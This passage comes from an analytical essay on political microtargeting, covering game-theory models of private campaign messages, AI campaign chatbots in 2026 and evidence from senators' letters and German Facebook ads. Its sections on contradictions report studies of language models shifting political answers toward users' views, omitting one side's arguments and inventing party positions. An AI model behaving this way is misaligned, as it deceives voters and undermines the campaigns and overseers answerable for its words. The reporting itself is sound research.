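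Voters in the model understand the challenger's strategy, but they do not think through what it means for their own vote. They care about backing the right candidate, not just about the result, and each landlord judges the message she received. A landlord who cared only about the result would reason that her vote matters only if renters also support Hadley, which they do only when x is at most 0.2. She would then expect to lose 0.12, just as if she had read the renters' message, and would vote no. Titova shows that the challenger's chance of winning falls back to zero if all voters reason like this. *Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) reports a similar result for voters who all want the same thing. Private messages help the sender if people vote on their own message alone, but under the sender's best strategy, voting that way is in no voter's interest.

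Few people in a large electorate think about the rare case in which their vote decides the result. Titova's assumption is probably closer to how people vote, and a candidate still has some chance of winning as long as voters care at all about whom they vote for.

### Promises that nobody can check

In Titova's model, the challenger can prove what he says. A real candidate can sometimes prove claims about her record, such as how she voted on the council, but a promise about next year is cheap talk because she can't prove she will keep it. If Hadley could say anything to anyone, she would tell renters that x is −0.2 and landlords that it is 0.4, whatever the truth. Voters who understood this would ignore her, learn nothing about x, and expect to lose 0.33. Titova therefore finds that cheap talk on a single issue cannot win elections that public advertising would lose.

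That result depends entirely on the voters' scepticism. If they believe whatever Hadley tells them, renters who hear "−0.2" expect to gain 0.04, landlords who hear "0.4" expect to gain 0.16, and she wins every time. Contradictory promises therefore help her more than any true message if both groups believe them, but don't help her at all if both see through them.

Cheap talk can be more powerful when there are several issues. *Expert advice to a voting body* (Schnakenberg, 2015) finds that an expert who knows what a proposal would do can sometimes persuade voters to pass it even though it leaves every voter worse off on average.

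In a made-up example, a new stadium would make one of three neighbourhoods gain 3 points and the other two lose 2 each. Only the city's planner knows which neighbourhood will gain, and she wants the stadium built. If she says nothing, each neighbourhood expects to lose a third of a point and votes no. If she truthfully names one that will not gain, the other two each have an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 2. They expect to gain half a point, so they vote yes and outvote the third. The planner has no reason to lie, since the stadium passes whichever losing neighbourhood she names, but the three neighbourhoods together always lose a point.

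Schnakenberg shows that this kind of manipulation is possible under any voting rule that allows group preferences to form a cycle, with a majority preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The planner made her announcement in public, so publishing it would change nothing. But Titova cites Schnakenberg's model as an exception among cheap-talk models, because a sender with several issues does better in private, where he can raise a different issue with each voter.

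Candidates can also make cheap talk believable by admitting to unpopular views. Kartik and Van Weelden (2017), in *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections*, explain why voters might reward this. If voters are unsure of a politician's views, she will worry about her reputation in office and choose policies that make her look like one of them, even when those policies are bad. A politician who has openly disagreed with voters has no such image to protect. Voters may therefore prefer a "known devil" to an "unknown angel". Their example is Richard Nixon, whose anti-communism was so well known that he could go to China without looking soft.

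In the model, candidates who share the voters' views always say so, and candidates who disagree with voters sometimes admit it. Such campaigns inform voters but do not always benefit them. If voters start out thinking that a candidate probably disagrees with them, they would be better off with campaigns that conveyed no information, because a candidate who claims to agree in an informative campaign will pander more once in office. Voters gain from the information over a range of more favourable starting beliefs.

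Schnakenberg's *Directional cheap talk in electoral campaigns* describes another way cheap talk can inform voters. When an election involves several issues, two competing candidates can credibly reveal which direction their views lie from the centre.

Kartik and Van Weelden model a single representative voter, so their candidate has to choose between candour and flattery. With private messages, Hadley could admit to landlords that she favours a cap, then tell a second group that she opposes one, as they do. The landlords would reward her for candour she had not shown everyone.

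### Two candidates who target voters

Competition between candidates helps voters a great deal in one well-known model and not at all in another. *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning* (Schipper and Woo, 2012; journal version 2019) models an election in which candidates can send each group a message about any number of issues. Candidates can be vague or leave issues out, but they cannot lie. Voters are unaware of some issues until a candidate raises them. The election still has the same result as if everyone had known about every issue and every position.

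This is because voters can draw conclusions from a candidate's silence. If Hadley had good news for landlords about rents, she would tell them, so when she doesn't mention rents they assume the worst. Her opponent will also raise any issue on which she would disappoint them. Her silence is harder to interpret in a public campaign, because she might be keeping quiet to avoid upsetting renters. Renters don't see her private messages to landlords, so voters in Schipper and Woo's model can learn more from private messages than from public ones.

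Schipper and Woo give examples in which the result fails because candidates face no competition, candidates cannot target their messages, or voters are poor at this kind of reasoning. In the last case, attack ads restore the result because an opponent tells voters what they failed to infer. In the 2017 version of the paper, Schipper and Woo add that voters need competition only to find out about issues they had never considered, since they can work out a candidate's position on a familiar issue without it.

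Bizzotto and Solow (2019), in *Electoral Competition with Strategic Disclosure*, also let two truthful candidates target voters, but they find that candidates may adopt wasteful policies. In their model, each group wants a local project that costs everyone else more than it is worth to the group. A candidate can promise one project or none. Informed voters see each candidate's whole platform. Other voters see one item from each, and with microtargeting the candidate chooses which item each group sees.

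Suppose a city has five equal neighbourhoods, and each wants a swimming pool. A pool is worth $12 to each person nearby and costs each person elsewhere $5. For every nearby resident who gains $12, four people elsewhere lose $20 in total, so the city should build no pools. But if Hadley promises a pool to the first neighbourhood and tells each of the others only that she will not build one there, most people in the other four won't know they will be paying for it. In Bizzotto and Solow's model, support rises and falls in proportion to what voters expect to gain. If 30% of voters are informed, Hadley gains support worth $12 in the first neighbourhood and loses support worth 30% of $20, or $6, in the others. If voters had expected no pools, the promise gains her more support than it loses whenever fewer than 60% are informed.

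If Hadley had to send everyone the same message, she would lose votes by promising the pool. She could announce it to the whole city and lose the other four neighbourhoods, or hide it from everyone and win no votes from uninformed voters in the first. Bizzotto and Solow find that when everyone gets the same message, candidates choose the efficient policy as long as some voters are informed.

An honest candidate cannot easily escape the wasteful outcome either. If she decides to build no pools, she can show each neighbourhood only that it won't get one, and suspicious voters will assume she has promised a pool to someone else. Attack ads help, because an opponent can reveal her whole platform, but wasteful outcomes are still possible in some cases.

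Bizzotto and Solow attribute their disagreement with Schipper and Woo to how much a message can contain. Schipper and Woo's candidates can describe their positions on many issues at once, so a voter can ask why one is missing. Bizzotto and Solow's candidates can never reveal a full platform, so every message leaves something out and voters learn nothing from the omission. The models also differ in that Bizzotto and Solow's candidates choose their positions, while Schipper and Woo's have fixed ones, so voters in Schipper and Woo's model could learn everything about two bad candidates.

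Neither model involves a broken promise. Hadley would build the pool, keeping her word to everyone, and the city would still be worse off.

### Not knowing who is speaking

A landlord who receives a message about rents may not know whether the sender favours landlords or renters. *Microtargeting, voters' unawareness, and democracy* (van Gils, Müller and Prüfer, 2024) studies how much this matters when the sender is an interest group rather than a candidate. The group knows whether circumstances favour a left-wing or a right-wing policy, and it can lie. Voters called moderates would change their vote if they learned the truth, while those called radicals prefer the same party either way but still benefit from accurate news.

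In this model, moderate interest groups want moderate voters to know the truth. When these groups have to speak publicly, they inform radical voters too. Private messages let them tell radicals something else, so radicals stop believing anything they hear. Moderate voters lose most when the sender's politics are hidden, because they can no longer tell a trustworthy group from a radical one. Voters do best with public messages from known senders and worst with private messages from unknown ones. Only ignorance about the sender, not targeting alone, can change who wins the election.

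Targeting never helps voters in this model, whereas in Schipper and Woo's it gives them full information. Van Gils and colleagues attribute the difference to whether senders can lie. Schipper and Woo's candidates can be vague but must tell the truth, so voters can draw conclusions from what they omit. A sender who can lie doesn't need to omit anything, which leaves voters no omissions to learn from.

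van Gils, Müller and Prüfer (2026), in *Microtargeting and voters' unawareness*, tested a simpler version in a Vienna laboratory. The full experiment had 432 participants, mostly students, in 36 sessions. In each round a group of four consisted of a sender, two "majority" voters and one "minority" voter. The computer picked one of two states at random and showed it only to the sender. In one state the majority voters earned 90 points each by voting for party X and 27 by voting for party Y, and in the other state it was the reverse. The minority voter always had the opposite interest. Anyone could abstain for 60 points. The sender was on the majority's side two times in three, earned more when people voted the way its side wanted, and could tell each type of voter that either state was the true one.

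The main analysis covers 144 participants, who all first played 40 rounds with private messages from senders whose side was hidden. For the next 40 rounds, some continued as before, some had senders who had to send everyone the same message, some knew which side the sender was on, and some had both changes. Van Gils and colleagues analysed the last 20 rounds of each half, after people had learned the game.

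| Estimated outcome | Private, side hidden | Same message to all | Side disclosed | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-side senders tell minority voters the truth | 60% | 85%* | 54% | 94%* |
| Average points, majority voters | 67.7 | 66.4 | 77.3* | 75.9* |
| Average points, minority voters | 61.5 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 77.2* |
| Majority's party wins (majority-side sender) | 72% | 52%* | 88%* | 80% |
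| Majority's party loses (minority-side sender) | 53% | 46% | 50% | 30%* |

An asterisk marks a difference from the first column that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

With private messages and hidden senders, minority voters averaged 61.5 points, barely more than the 60 they could have had by ignoring every message and abstaining. Senders on the majority's side told majority voters the truth 88% of the time but minority voters only 60%. Requiring one message for everybody made these senders much more honest with the minority. It also made senders on the minority's side less honest with their own voters, because any lie meant for the majority now reached them too, and minority voters gained little overall.

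When the sender was friendly, the ban on targeting also cut the majority's chance of winning from 72% to 52%. Van Gils and colleagues count this as a harm, but part of it is hard to regret. They had predicted the fall because they expected minority voters to be better informed and to vote for their own interests more often, and they consider individual voters' choices more important for democratic legitimacy than the overall result.

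The paper concludes that disclosure alone raised the payoffs of both groups, but the evidence is clear only for majority voters. The minority's average gain of 5.1 points was not statistically significant, and minority voters clearly gained only when the sender was on their side. The two changes together produced the largest gain for minority voters and made the majority's party less likely to lose, but not significantly more likely to win.

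In the laboratory experiment, disclosure showed voters which side the sender was really on. A real ad with the line "Paid for by Hadley for Mayor" names the speaker but does not show whether she favours renters or landlords, which her private promises conceal. The experiment is therefore better evidence about groups with a known cause and a misleading name than about candidates. It also differed from an election because participants earned points for their own vote, whoever won, and senders described facts and made no promises.

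### When politicians know what voters need

Campaigns also use voter data to decide what to promise. *Should Politicians be Informed?* (Senkov and Samsonov, 2024) compares politicians who can promise a local service, such as a clinic, to particular voters with politicians who can choose only how many people will get it. Poorer voters value the service more and lean towards the challenger. The winner keeps whatever is left of the budget, so both politicians want to win while spending as little as possible.

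Voters gain from informed politicians when the budget is small or the service is very valuable. An informed incumbent then wins by offering the service to the challenger's poorer supporters, who need it more than most people, whereas an uninformed incumbent gives it to people at random. When the budget is large, informed politicians compete for a small group of fairly well-off swing voters, and the incumbent can win by serving only them.

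Senkov and Samsonov plot a case in which the service has a value of 0.9, on a scale where offering a service valued at 1 could win over even the challenger's firmest supporters. Their formulas imply that if the budget could cover 10% of voters, an informed incumbent serves all 10% and an uninformed one only about 4%. If it could cover 40%, an informed incumbent serves about 16%, all of them richer than average, and an uninformed one serves about 20%, rich and poor alike. In this case voters are better off with uninformed politicians once the budget could cover more than about 28% of them.

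Eldar and Hidir, in *Political influence through microtargeting*, also find that a campaign may do best to target its opponent's supporters, but for a different reason. In their model, messages help voters discover their own preferences. Targeting the opponent's supporters amounts to negative campaigning, and the voters targeted do not always benefit.

Voters in Senkov and Samsonov's model see what both politicians have promised, and the winner keeps their own promises. The gains come from knowing who needs a clinic and do not depend on hiding the promise from anyone else. A city could let Hadley use data to find those people and still require her to make the promise in public.

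### What language models change

Each of these models relies on assumptions that a chatbot makes more or less realistic, though none of the models includes one. Titova's challenger can send every group its own message at no cost. Hadley's staff could once have written separate messages for a few groups, and a language model could write one for every voter in the city.

Conversation with a chatbot also weakens Bizzotto and Solow's limit of one item per message. A landlord who suspects his taxes will pay for someone else's swimming pool can ask about it, then ask about the other neighbourhoods. This moves campaigning closer to Schipper and Woo's model, and a chatbot that avoids a direct question reveals more than an advertisement that never raised the subject. If both candidates have chatbots, Titova's one-sided advantage shrinks too, though the campaign with better data may keep some of it.

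All of this helps voters only if the answers are true. A landlord can check Hadley's voting record if a chatbot links to it, but he cannot check the chatbot's claim that she will not cap rents, so that claim is cheap talk. Van Gils and colleagues assume that senders can lie, which is therefore more realistic for promises about the future than the other targeting models' assumption that they cannot.

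The least realistic assumption is that voters know the sender's strategy. Titova's landlords know exactly which range Hadley would have named for every possible x, and they use this to interpret a vague message. A real landlord might guess at the strategy behind a leaflet that his whole street received. The strategy of a chatbot that adapts to each reply is much harder to guess, because he has seen only his own conversation. He may trust the chatbot too much, so that contradictory promises can win his vote, or too little, so that he dismisses a promise Hadley means to keep.

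## How campaigns use AI to write and deliver individual messages

The process that leads to a landlord texting with Hadley's chatbot begins with a list of names. In the United States, that list is usually the voter file, a state's register of voters that shows their names, addresses and which elections they voted in, but not whom they voted for. Campaigns and their suppliers add phone numbers and estimates of what each person thinks. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text people it believed were undecided, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

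A language model can also guess people's political leanings from what they write online. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to tell Republicans from Democrats by their posts about subjects other than politics, such as religion, science and music. On the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.5, the model scored 0.69 for Debate.org users and 0.80 for Reddit users when the researchers counted only the posts it was most confident about. The Reddit users were a fairly easy test because the researchers had picked people whose comments were popular in openly partisan forums, and undecided voters would probably be harder to classify.

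Hadley mostly wants to know whether someone rents or lets property, and her chatbot doesn't have to infer that. It can ask.

### From approved material to a reply

The campaign next supplies the chatbot with material about the candidate. Clients of Convos, which sells campaign chatbots, provide the candidate's biography, platform, policies and events, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. Deseret News (2026) also lists past remarks and favourite talking points. The texting firm Subtext and its partner aKillion sell a "candidate persona" that draws on the official platform, the voting record and approved messaging.

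Vendors call this step training, but a simpler method can do the same job. Software searches the campaign's documents for passages relevant to the voter's question and sends them, with written instructions, to an existing language model, which writes the answer. Convos's chief executive, Tom Carroll, told Wisconsin Public Radio that his product differs from ChatGPT because it relies only on the client's data. That describes where the facts come from, but the sentences are still new. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaign chatbots as running on the same kind of model as ChatGPT.

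A person nearly always writes the first text. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that the AI is used only once the recipient answers (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). Convos advises its clients to keep the first text to a sentence, an introduction and a question, and promises a reply to any answer within 30 seconds. So the text that staff have read contains the least information, and policy comes up only later.

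Campaigns have used phone calls in the same way. Before the 2024 election, an AI caller named Ashley phoned voters in Pennsylvania for the congressional candidate Shamaine Daniels, introducing itself as an "artificial intelligence volunteer." *A Democratic campaign deploys the first synthetic AI caller* describes this as probably the first interactive phone campaign of its kind. US regulators restricted calls with AI-generated voices in 2024, after fake calls in Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats to skip their primary. Texting has since drawn more attention than calls.

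In the last step, campaign chatbots record what each voter cares about, and campaigns use those notes to shape later messages. A renter who complains to Hadley's chatbot about her landlord has told the campaign that she rents, what bothers her and which promise might win her vote. Anyone who gets a Convos text can also reply to the number at any time until the campaign ends.

### Who used campaign chatbots in 2026

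Nobody has a full count of the campaigns that used these tools in the 2026 midterms. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, aimed for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that number by July. aKillion's chief executive said many of his clients were running for office. Marty Santalucia, a partner at a third firm, Vector Political, said it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations by July.

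Santalucia also told Javaid that 5–10% of people respond, and that 10–20% of those go on to exchange ten or more texts. The 5–10% figure is hard to reconcile with his totals. If all 2.5 million texts had gone to different people, a 5% response rate would mean 125,000 people writing back, several times the number of conversations he reported. Perhaps many people got several texts, or a one-word reply doesn't count as a conversation. Vector's conversations are 0.8–1.2% of its texts. That rate is probably a better guide to how many people respond to a mass text, since in Wisconsin Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters and just over 10,000 answered, or about 0.9%.

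In a city of 300,000 voters, one per cent is 3,000 private conversations, more than a mayoral candidate could have in person.

Santalucia and Wilson both say that Republicans have adopted the technology faster than Democrats. Wilson thinks this is because people on the left care more about AI's environmental footprint and its effect on jobs. Yet the users who have spoken publicly include Defend Our Courts, which backed a liberal judge, and Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. Parsi calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people don't want. He told CBS News that using chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign.

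Most clients prefer not to be named. Some regard the method as a trade secret, Santalucia said, and the firms don't know how the public will react to it. Press reports are therefore a poor sample of what campaigns did. According to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*, Donald Trump's 2016 campaign seemed uninterested in data while it was relying heavily on digital advertising, and the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may not become public until 2027 or later.

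*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), published two weeks after the midterms, cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for information about the election. That figure covers chatbots that voters choose to consult. A campaign chatbot texts voters first, so it also reaches people who would never have thought to ask one.

### Japan and India

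Japan has the best-documented case outside the United States. Team Mirai, a party founded by software engineers, won 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026. In separate conversations with voters, its chatbot explained the proposals in the party's published manifesto and collected responses to them. *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (The Star, 2026) reported that the chatbot had received nearly 39,000 questions and almost 6,200 suggestions. *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that voters can see whether and how the party adopts their suggestions. After reviewing the suggestions, Team Mirai still opposed the sales tax cut that its larger rivals wanted and offered a child tax credit instead.

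AI-generated images made less difference to India's 2024 general election than many people had predicted. Chauchard and Garimella (2026), in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, examined images that WhatsApp users in Uttar Pradesh donated for research. At least 1.1% were AI-generated, and most of those were harmless greetings or devotional or patriotic art. Their finding doesn't cover text conversations or phone calls, where private promises would be more likely to appear.

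### Contradictions by instruction

Hadley's staff could most simply make her chatbot contradict itself by writing opposite answers for renters and landlords into its instructions. Neither Javaid nor Wisconsin Public Radio reports a campaign doing this. A milder instruction, such as "talk about whatever matters most to this voter", would produce selective disclosure, which many campaigns would consider ordinary courtesy.

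### Contradictions by agreement

A chatbot can also contradict itself without any such instruction, because language models tend to shift towards the views of whoever they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of political questions that differed only in loaded words, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, switched sides in 16.9% of pairs. The three closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, did so in 4.2%.

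The closed models varied widely around their average. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. When the closed models answered in their own words, which is closer to a text conversation, they switched in only 1.2% of pairs. How exposed a campaign is to this problem therefore depends a good deal on which model its vendor picked, which voters are unlikely to know.

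Telling a model about the user's politics had a steadier effect. On a five-point scale, answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and as much as 1.48 for the open-weight Qwen 3.6. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT gave different answers to invented users even though their statements about themselves mentioned no party.

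A campaign chatbot represents one side, but that may not keep it from shifting toward the user's views. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* by assigning political personas to five models and varying what the models knew about the user. The persona changed where a model started, but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far users could move it from there.

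In another part of the experiment, with 13 models and no personas, Fu and colleagues had other language models mark each answer for bias. The share of answers that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% when the user gave no opinion to 28% when the user stated one. This is very close to selective disclosure, although nobody had asked the models to do it. One model, Kimi-K2.5, instead moved away from the opinions users stated.

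These experiments probably overstate the risk on questions that a candidate has already settled. The personas were broad types, such as a devout conservative, and the models were commenting on news items. A chatbot that has been given the written pledge "Hadley will cap rents" is much less free to adapt its answer to the voter. Problems are more likely on questions the programme doesn't cover. Suppose it doesn't specify whether the cap applies to small landlords, and a man who lets out one flat asks about this. An agreeable chatbot might tell him that Hadley would exempt small landlords. If his tenant then asks whether the cap would cover her flat, the same chatbot might tell her that it would.

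### Contradictions by invention

The model in that example guessed at what each person hoped to hear, but a model can also fill a gap with a guess unrelated to the listener. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke et al., 2025) tested two German chatbots meant to explain party positions from the parties' manifestos. It compared the chatbots' answers with the parties' own answers to 38 statements in the Wahl-O-Mat, an official tool that matches voters with parties. Wahl.Chat's answer differed from the party's in 25% of cases, often because it said "neutral" where the party had agreed or disagreed. In 5.53% of cases it gave the opposite answer. Wahlweise's answers differed from the parties' more than half the time.

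One of the reversals shows how this happens. The Free Democrats, a pro-market party, had said that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. Wahl.Chat found passages about the party's support for climate-friendly heating and openness to all technologies, and inferred that it "could be opposed". When the researchers insisted on a yes or no, the chatbot answered no and gave the same reasoning. When asked about facial recognition at railway stations, it said the far-right AfD was against it under one wording of the question and in favour under another. Some answers also changed from one day to the next.

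Wahl.Chat ran on a version of GPT-4 in early 2025, and newer models make fewer mistakes of this sort. But if Hadley's chatbot answered one policy question in each of 25,000 conversations and reversed her position in only 0.5% of them, about a tenth of Wahl.Chat's rate, 125 people would still hear the opposite of what she intends.

Bode and Groome report a more recent audit in which AI models correctly answered questions about when, where and how to vote roughly 92–95% of the time. Those questions are easier because they have official answers. But if Hadley has never said whether small landlords would be exempt, the only correct reply is that she hasn't said, and a chatbot built to keep people talking may not give that reply.

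If a chatbot invents positions, they should reach renters and landlords more or less at random. But a chatbot that tends to agree with people will tell each group what it wants to hear, just as it would if Hadley had ordered it to. Transcripts that show this pattern therefore don't prove that a candidate planned to deceive anyone. An accuser would also need the chatbot's instructions.

### Ads that sort themselves

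On Facebook and Instagram, a campaign chooses who may see an ad, but Meta's software selects who in that audience sees it. *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Bär, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) compared the targeted and actual audiences of 81,549 ads from Germany's 2021 federal election. Every party except the AfD reached a younger audience than it had targeted, and every party except the Greens reached fewer women. The AfD's ads reached about 13% more men than it had targeted.

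A euro also bought far more views for some parties than for others, averaging 36 for a Green ad, 182 for a Free Democrat ad and 203 for an AfD ad. Bär and colleagues conclude that the algorithm favours populists. But the parties ran different ads for different audiences, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of the gap the algorithm caused.

Suppose Hadley buys two ads, one about the rent cap and one about building permits, and aims both at every adult in the city. If renters click on the first and landlords on the second, software designed to maximize clicks will show each group more of the ad it clicks on. After a week, most landlords may have seen only the ad about permits. Although Hadley meant to tell everyone about both, the effect is much the same as selective disclosure.

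Software can also turn one draft into dozens of versions, test them and keep showing each kind of user the version that does best. From "Hadley will make rents fair" it might produce "Hadley will stop your rent going up" and "Hadley will protect a fair return for owners". A staff member could approve both from a long list without knowing that tenants would see one and owners the other. The delivery software doesn't write promises, so it can't turn vague or partial messages into a contradiction unless the versions it chooses from already conflict.

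### Whose promise is it?

In *Campaigns Need AI Guardrails Before the 2026 Midterms*, published in Campaigns & Elections, Carroll argues that a campaign is responsible for every answer its AI gives and must correct the wrong ones. By that standard, Hadley could not deny making a promise just because no human wrote the words. Carroll adds that chatbots should not invent positions, should keep records that staff can review, and should pass sensitive or unexpected questions to a person. The standard is demanding, but it is also convenient for vendors because it puts the blame on their clients.

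There is still a good argument for holding Hadley responsible for what the software tells voters. She chose to let it speak in her name, she gains the votes it wins, and only she can read all its conversations. If she could disown its mistakes, she would have no reason to check for them, and a candidate who had deliberately ordered contradictory promises could blame the software.

Holding a candidate responsible for what her chatbot says is harder to justify when someone has tricked it into saying it. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, a firm that runs texting programmes for progressive campaigns, told Javaid that people can lead chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things". A rival's supporter could coax Hadley's chatbot into ruling out a rent cap and then publish the screenshot, and it would be unfair to treat that answer as her policy. A reasonable rule might hold her responsible for what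 the chatbot tells people who ask in good faith, and require her to send a correction to everyone who got a wrong answer, since a statement on her website would not reach them.

Vendors differ on how much a person should be involved. Subtext advertises a system that needs no "manual oversight", although Mitchell (2026) reports in *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns* that it sends more sensitive exchanges to human staff. That helps only if the software recognises which exchanges are sensitive, and a question about small landlords may look routine.

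Outside groups make the question harder. The Wisconsin chatbot that answered questions about Chris Taylor's record belonged to one such group, Defend Our Courts, and her campaign said that it "can't control the activity of outside groups". An outside group cannot make a commitment for her in the strict sense, but voters apply a looser test, under which it doesn't matter who made the statement. If the chatbot had promised something on Taylor's behalf, some voters would have felt that she owed it to them, and she might never have learned of the promise.

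### What the operators offer, and what their rivals object to

Vendors of campaign chatbots compare them with the mass texts that campaigns already send, which ask for money and rarely answer questions. With a chatbot, a voter picks the subject, gets a reply in seconds and can return at any hour. Carroll promises this "in any language". A city council candidate with three volunteers could not offer this by hand. Chatbots could also reach people campaigns skip because they seldom vote, the group Ann Ravel worried about. The campaign also learns things that a poll with fixed questions would miss. Santalucia says his firm is listening "at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before", and Parsi chose the tool because he wanted people to feel heard.

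Team Mirai is the best evidence that such listening can be real. But its voters commented on a manifesto that everyone could read, and they could see what became of their suggestions. A campaign can do all of this without making promises in private.

Bode and Groome report an audit in which AI models answered voting questions less accurately in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Campaign staff who read only English would also be less likely to catch a wrong promise in Spanish.

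Some critics work in the same industry. Josh Justice, who runs the texting firm Peerly, told Javaid that he doesn't think it is ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters, though he accepts it for analysing data or guiding volunteers. He said a disclaimer would make it "a lot better" but would defeat the campaigns' purpose. Andrew Missey, Convos's other founder, says however that some people talk for longer when they know they are texting with an AI, though his evidence is anecdotal. Some states already require campaigns to disclose their use of AI.

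Rifkin thinks the risk of false information outweighs the benefits. He and Justice both sell texting services in which people write the messages, so they have a commercial reason to say so, just as Carroll has a reason to disagree. Jessica Alter, whose nonprofit Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, says campaigns have overused texting until voters hate it, and she doubts that rescuing it is the best use of AI. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who sometimes gets five political texts a day, said that even when an AI offers her personalised information, she has no idea who is on the other side.

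## How often politicians tell different voters different things

Outsiders cannot yet read what campaign chatbots told voters in 2026, so they cannot count the contradictory promises in those conversations. But researchers have collected many of the letters and online ads that politicians sent to different people, and most of the tailoring they found changes the emphasis. Plainly contradictory promises have rarely been found, though with ads this is partly because few people were in a position to notice them.

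### Two letters to every senator

In 2007 a bill to overhaul US immigration law died in the Senate when its supporters lost a vote to end debate. Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling, in *Explaining Explanations*, used the immigration issue to compare what the same politician tells two people who want opposite things. Each of the 100 senators got two letters from constituents, one in favour of immigration reform and one against. All the letters in favour had the same wording, as did all the letters against, so no senator got more persuasive letters than another.

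Senators were as likely to answer people who disagreed with them as people who agreed, and equally likely to tell both groups how they had voted. Chipman (2015) reports in *Neil Malhotra*, an article about the research, that some senators sent both groups essentially the same letter, but most added details that suggested agreement with the reader. A senator who had voted for reform would admit this to an opponent of immigration, then mention her support for spending more on border security. A senator who had voted against it would tell a supporter of immigration about his efforts to reunite families and admit more skilled workers. Grose and colleagues call this "compensating".

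The senators chose which issues to mention, but this was milder than selective disclosure because they usually included the fact the reader would dislike. The researchers conclude that senators present themselves differently to different audiences "without being openly dishonest".

The second half of the research tested how such letters affect readers. Members of the public read the senators' real replies, some tailored and some not, and then answered questions about the senator. Nearly everyone who read an untailored letter knew how the senator had voted. Tailored letters cut that share nearly in half, to what Malhotra described to Chipman as basically "a coin flip." Readers were also more willing to support a senator who tailored the letter than one who simply explained the vote.

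So a letter can state the truth and still leave readers no more likely to know it than if they had guessed. Requiring candidates to state their main positions may not be enough to protect voters. If Hadley's chatbot told a landlord that she would cap rents, then spent three friendly paragraphs on faster permits and lower repair fees, he might well come away believing that she opposed the cap, even though a reporter who read the transcript would find nothing false in it.

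Even the voting record can be less clear than it looks. Malhotra points out that some senators vote for a bill and also vote against ending the filibuster that blocks it, so they can show each side a vote it likes. Grose and colleagues suggest that skilful explanations of this sort may help members of Congress hold positions far from their constituents' views and still win re-election. They also see a hopeful side, because the senators did not hide their votes and engaged with people who disagreed.

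The experiment is the best evidence available on private messages, because it compares what the same politician told two people about the same question. It is weaker evidence about promises. The Senate publishes its votes, so a senator who lied about one would have taken a large risk to please one constituent. A promise about next year carries less risk, because there is no record yet to check it against. The senators also knew almost nothing about the two letter-writers except their views on immigration, whereas a chatbot can ask a voter about anything.

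### Germany's 2021 election

The best-known pair of conflicting party ads comes from Germany. In April 2021, the satirical television show *ZDF Magazin Royale* asked its viewers to install Who Targets Me, a browser extension that records the political ads a person sees on Facebook and how the advertiser chose the audience. According to PPC Land's *Microtargeting practices raise privacy concerns ahead of snap election*, the show analysed 134,000 ads seen by 17,451 users and published its findings on 24 September, two days before the election. Every party in the Bundestag, the national parliament, had used microtargeting.

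Users whom Facebook associated with "green" interests saw ads from the Free Democrats (FDP) about the party's commitment to climate protection through state-set CO2 limits. Frequent travellers saw FDP ads that stressed the party's opposition to "state measures, restrictions, or bans" on climate.

The two ads contradict each other if read literally, because a limit set by the state is a state measure. But a government could cap the country's total emissions and let companies trade permits to emit, without banning anything. People could then fly as often as they liked, at a higher price. The FDP favours this kind of emissions trading, so it could argue that each ad described half of one policy. The ads would then be selective disclosure, since the travellers were not told about the limit and the green users were not told about the party's dislike of bans. This reading seems more plausible,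 although a traveller who took "state measures" literally had reason to expect something that the other ad ruled out.

Euronews' *German election* (2021) reported that the FDP had spent over €161,000 on more than 2,100 separate Facebook ads, or roughly €77 each. That gave the party many opportunities to contradict itself, although many of the ads may have been nearly identical, as with the Liberal Democrats in Britain. Medienanstalt NRW, the media regulator in North Rhine-Westphalia, found that the FDP's ads were seen more often than those of the Greens, who had spent the most.

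After the broadcast, noyb (2021), a European privacy group, asked people who still had the extension to donate their data. It wanted a "perfect case" to take to the authorities and compared the search to looking for a needle in a haystack. In March 2023, noyb filed complaints against six parties: the Christian Democrats (CDU), the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens, the Left, the AfD and the small Ecological Democratic Party.

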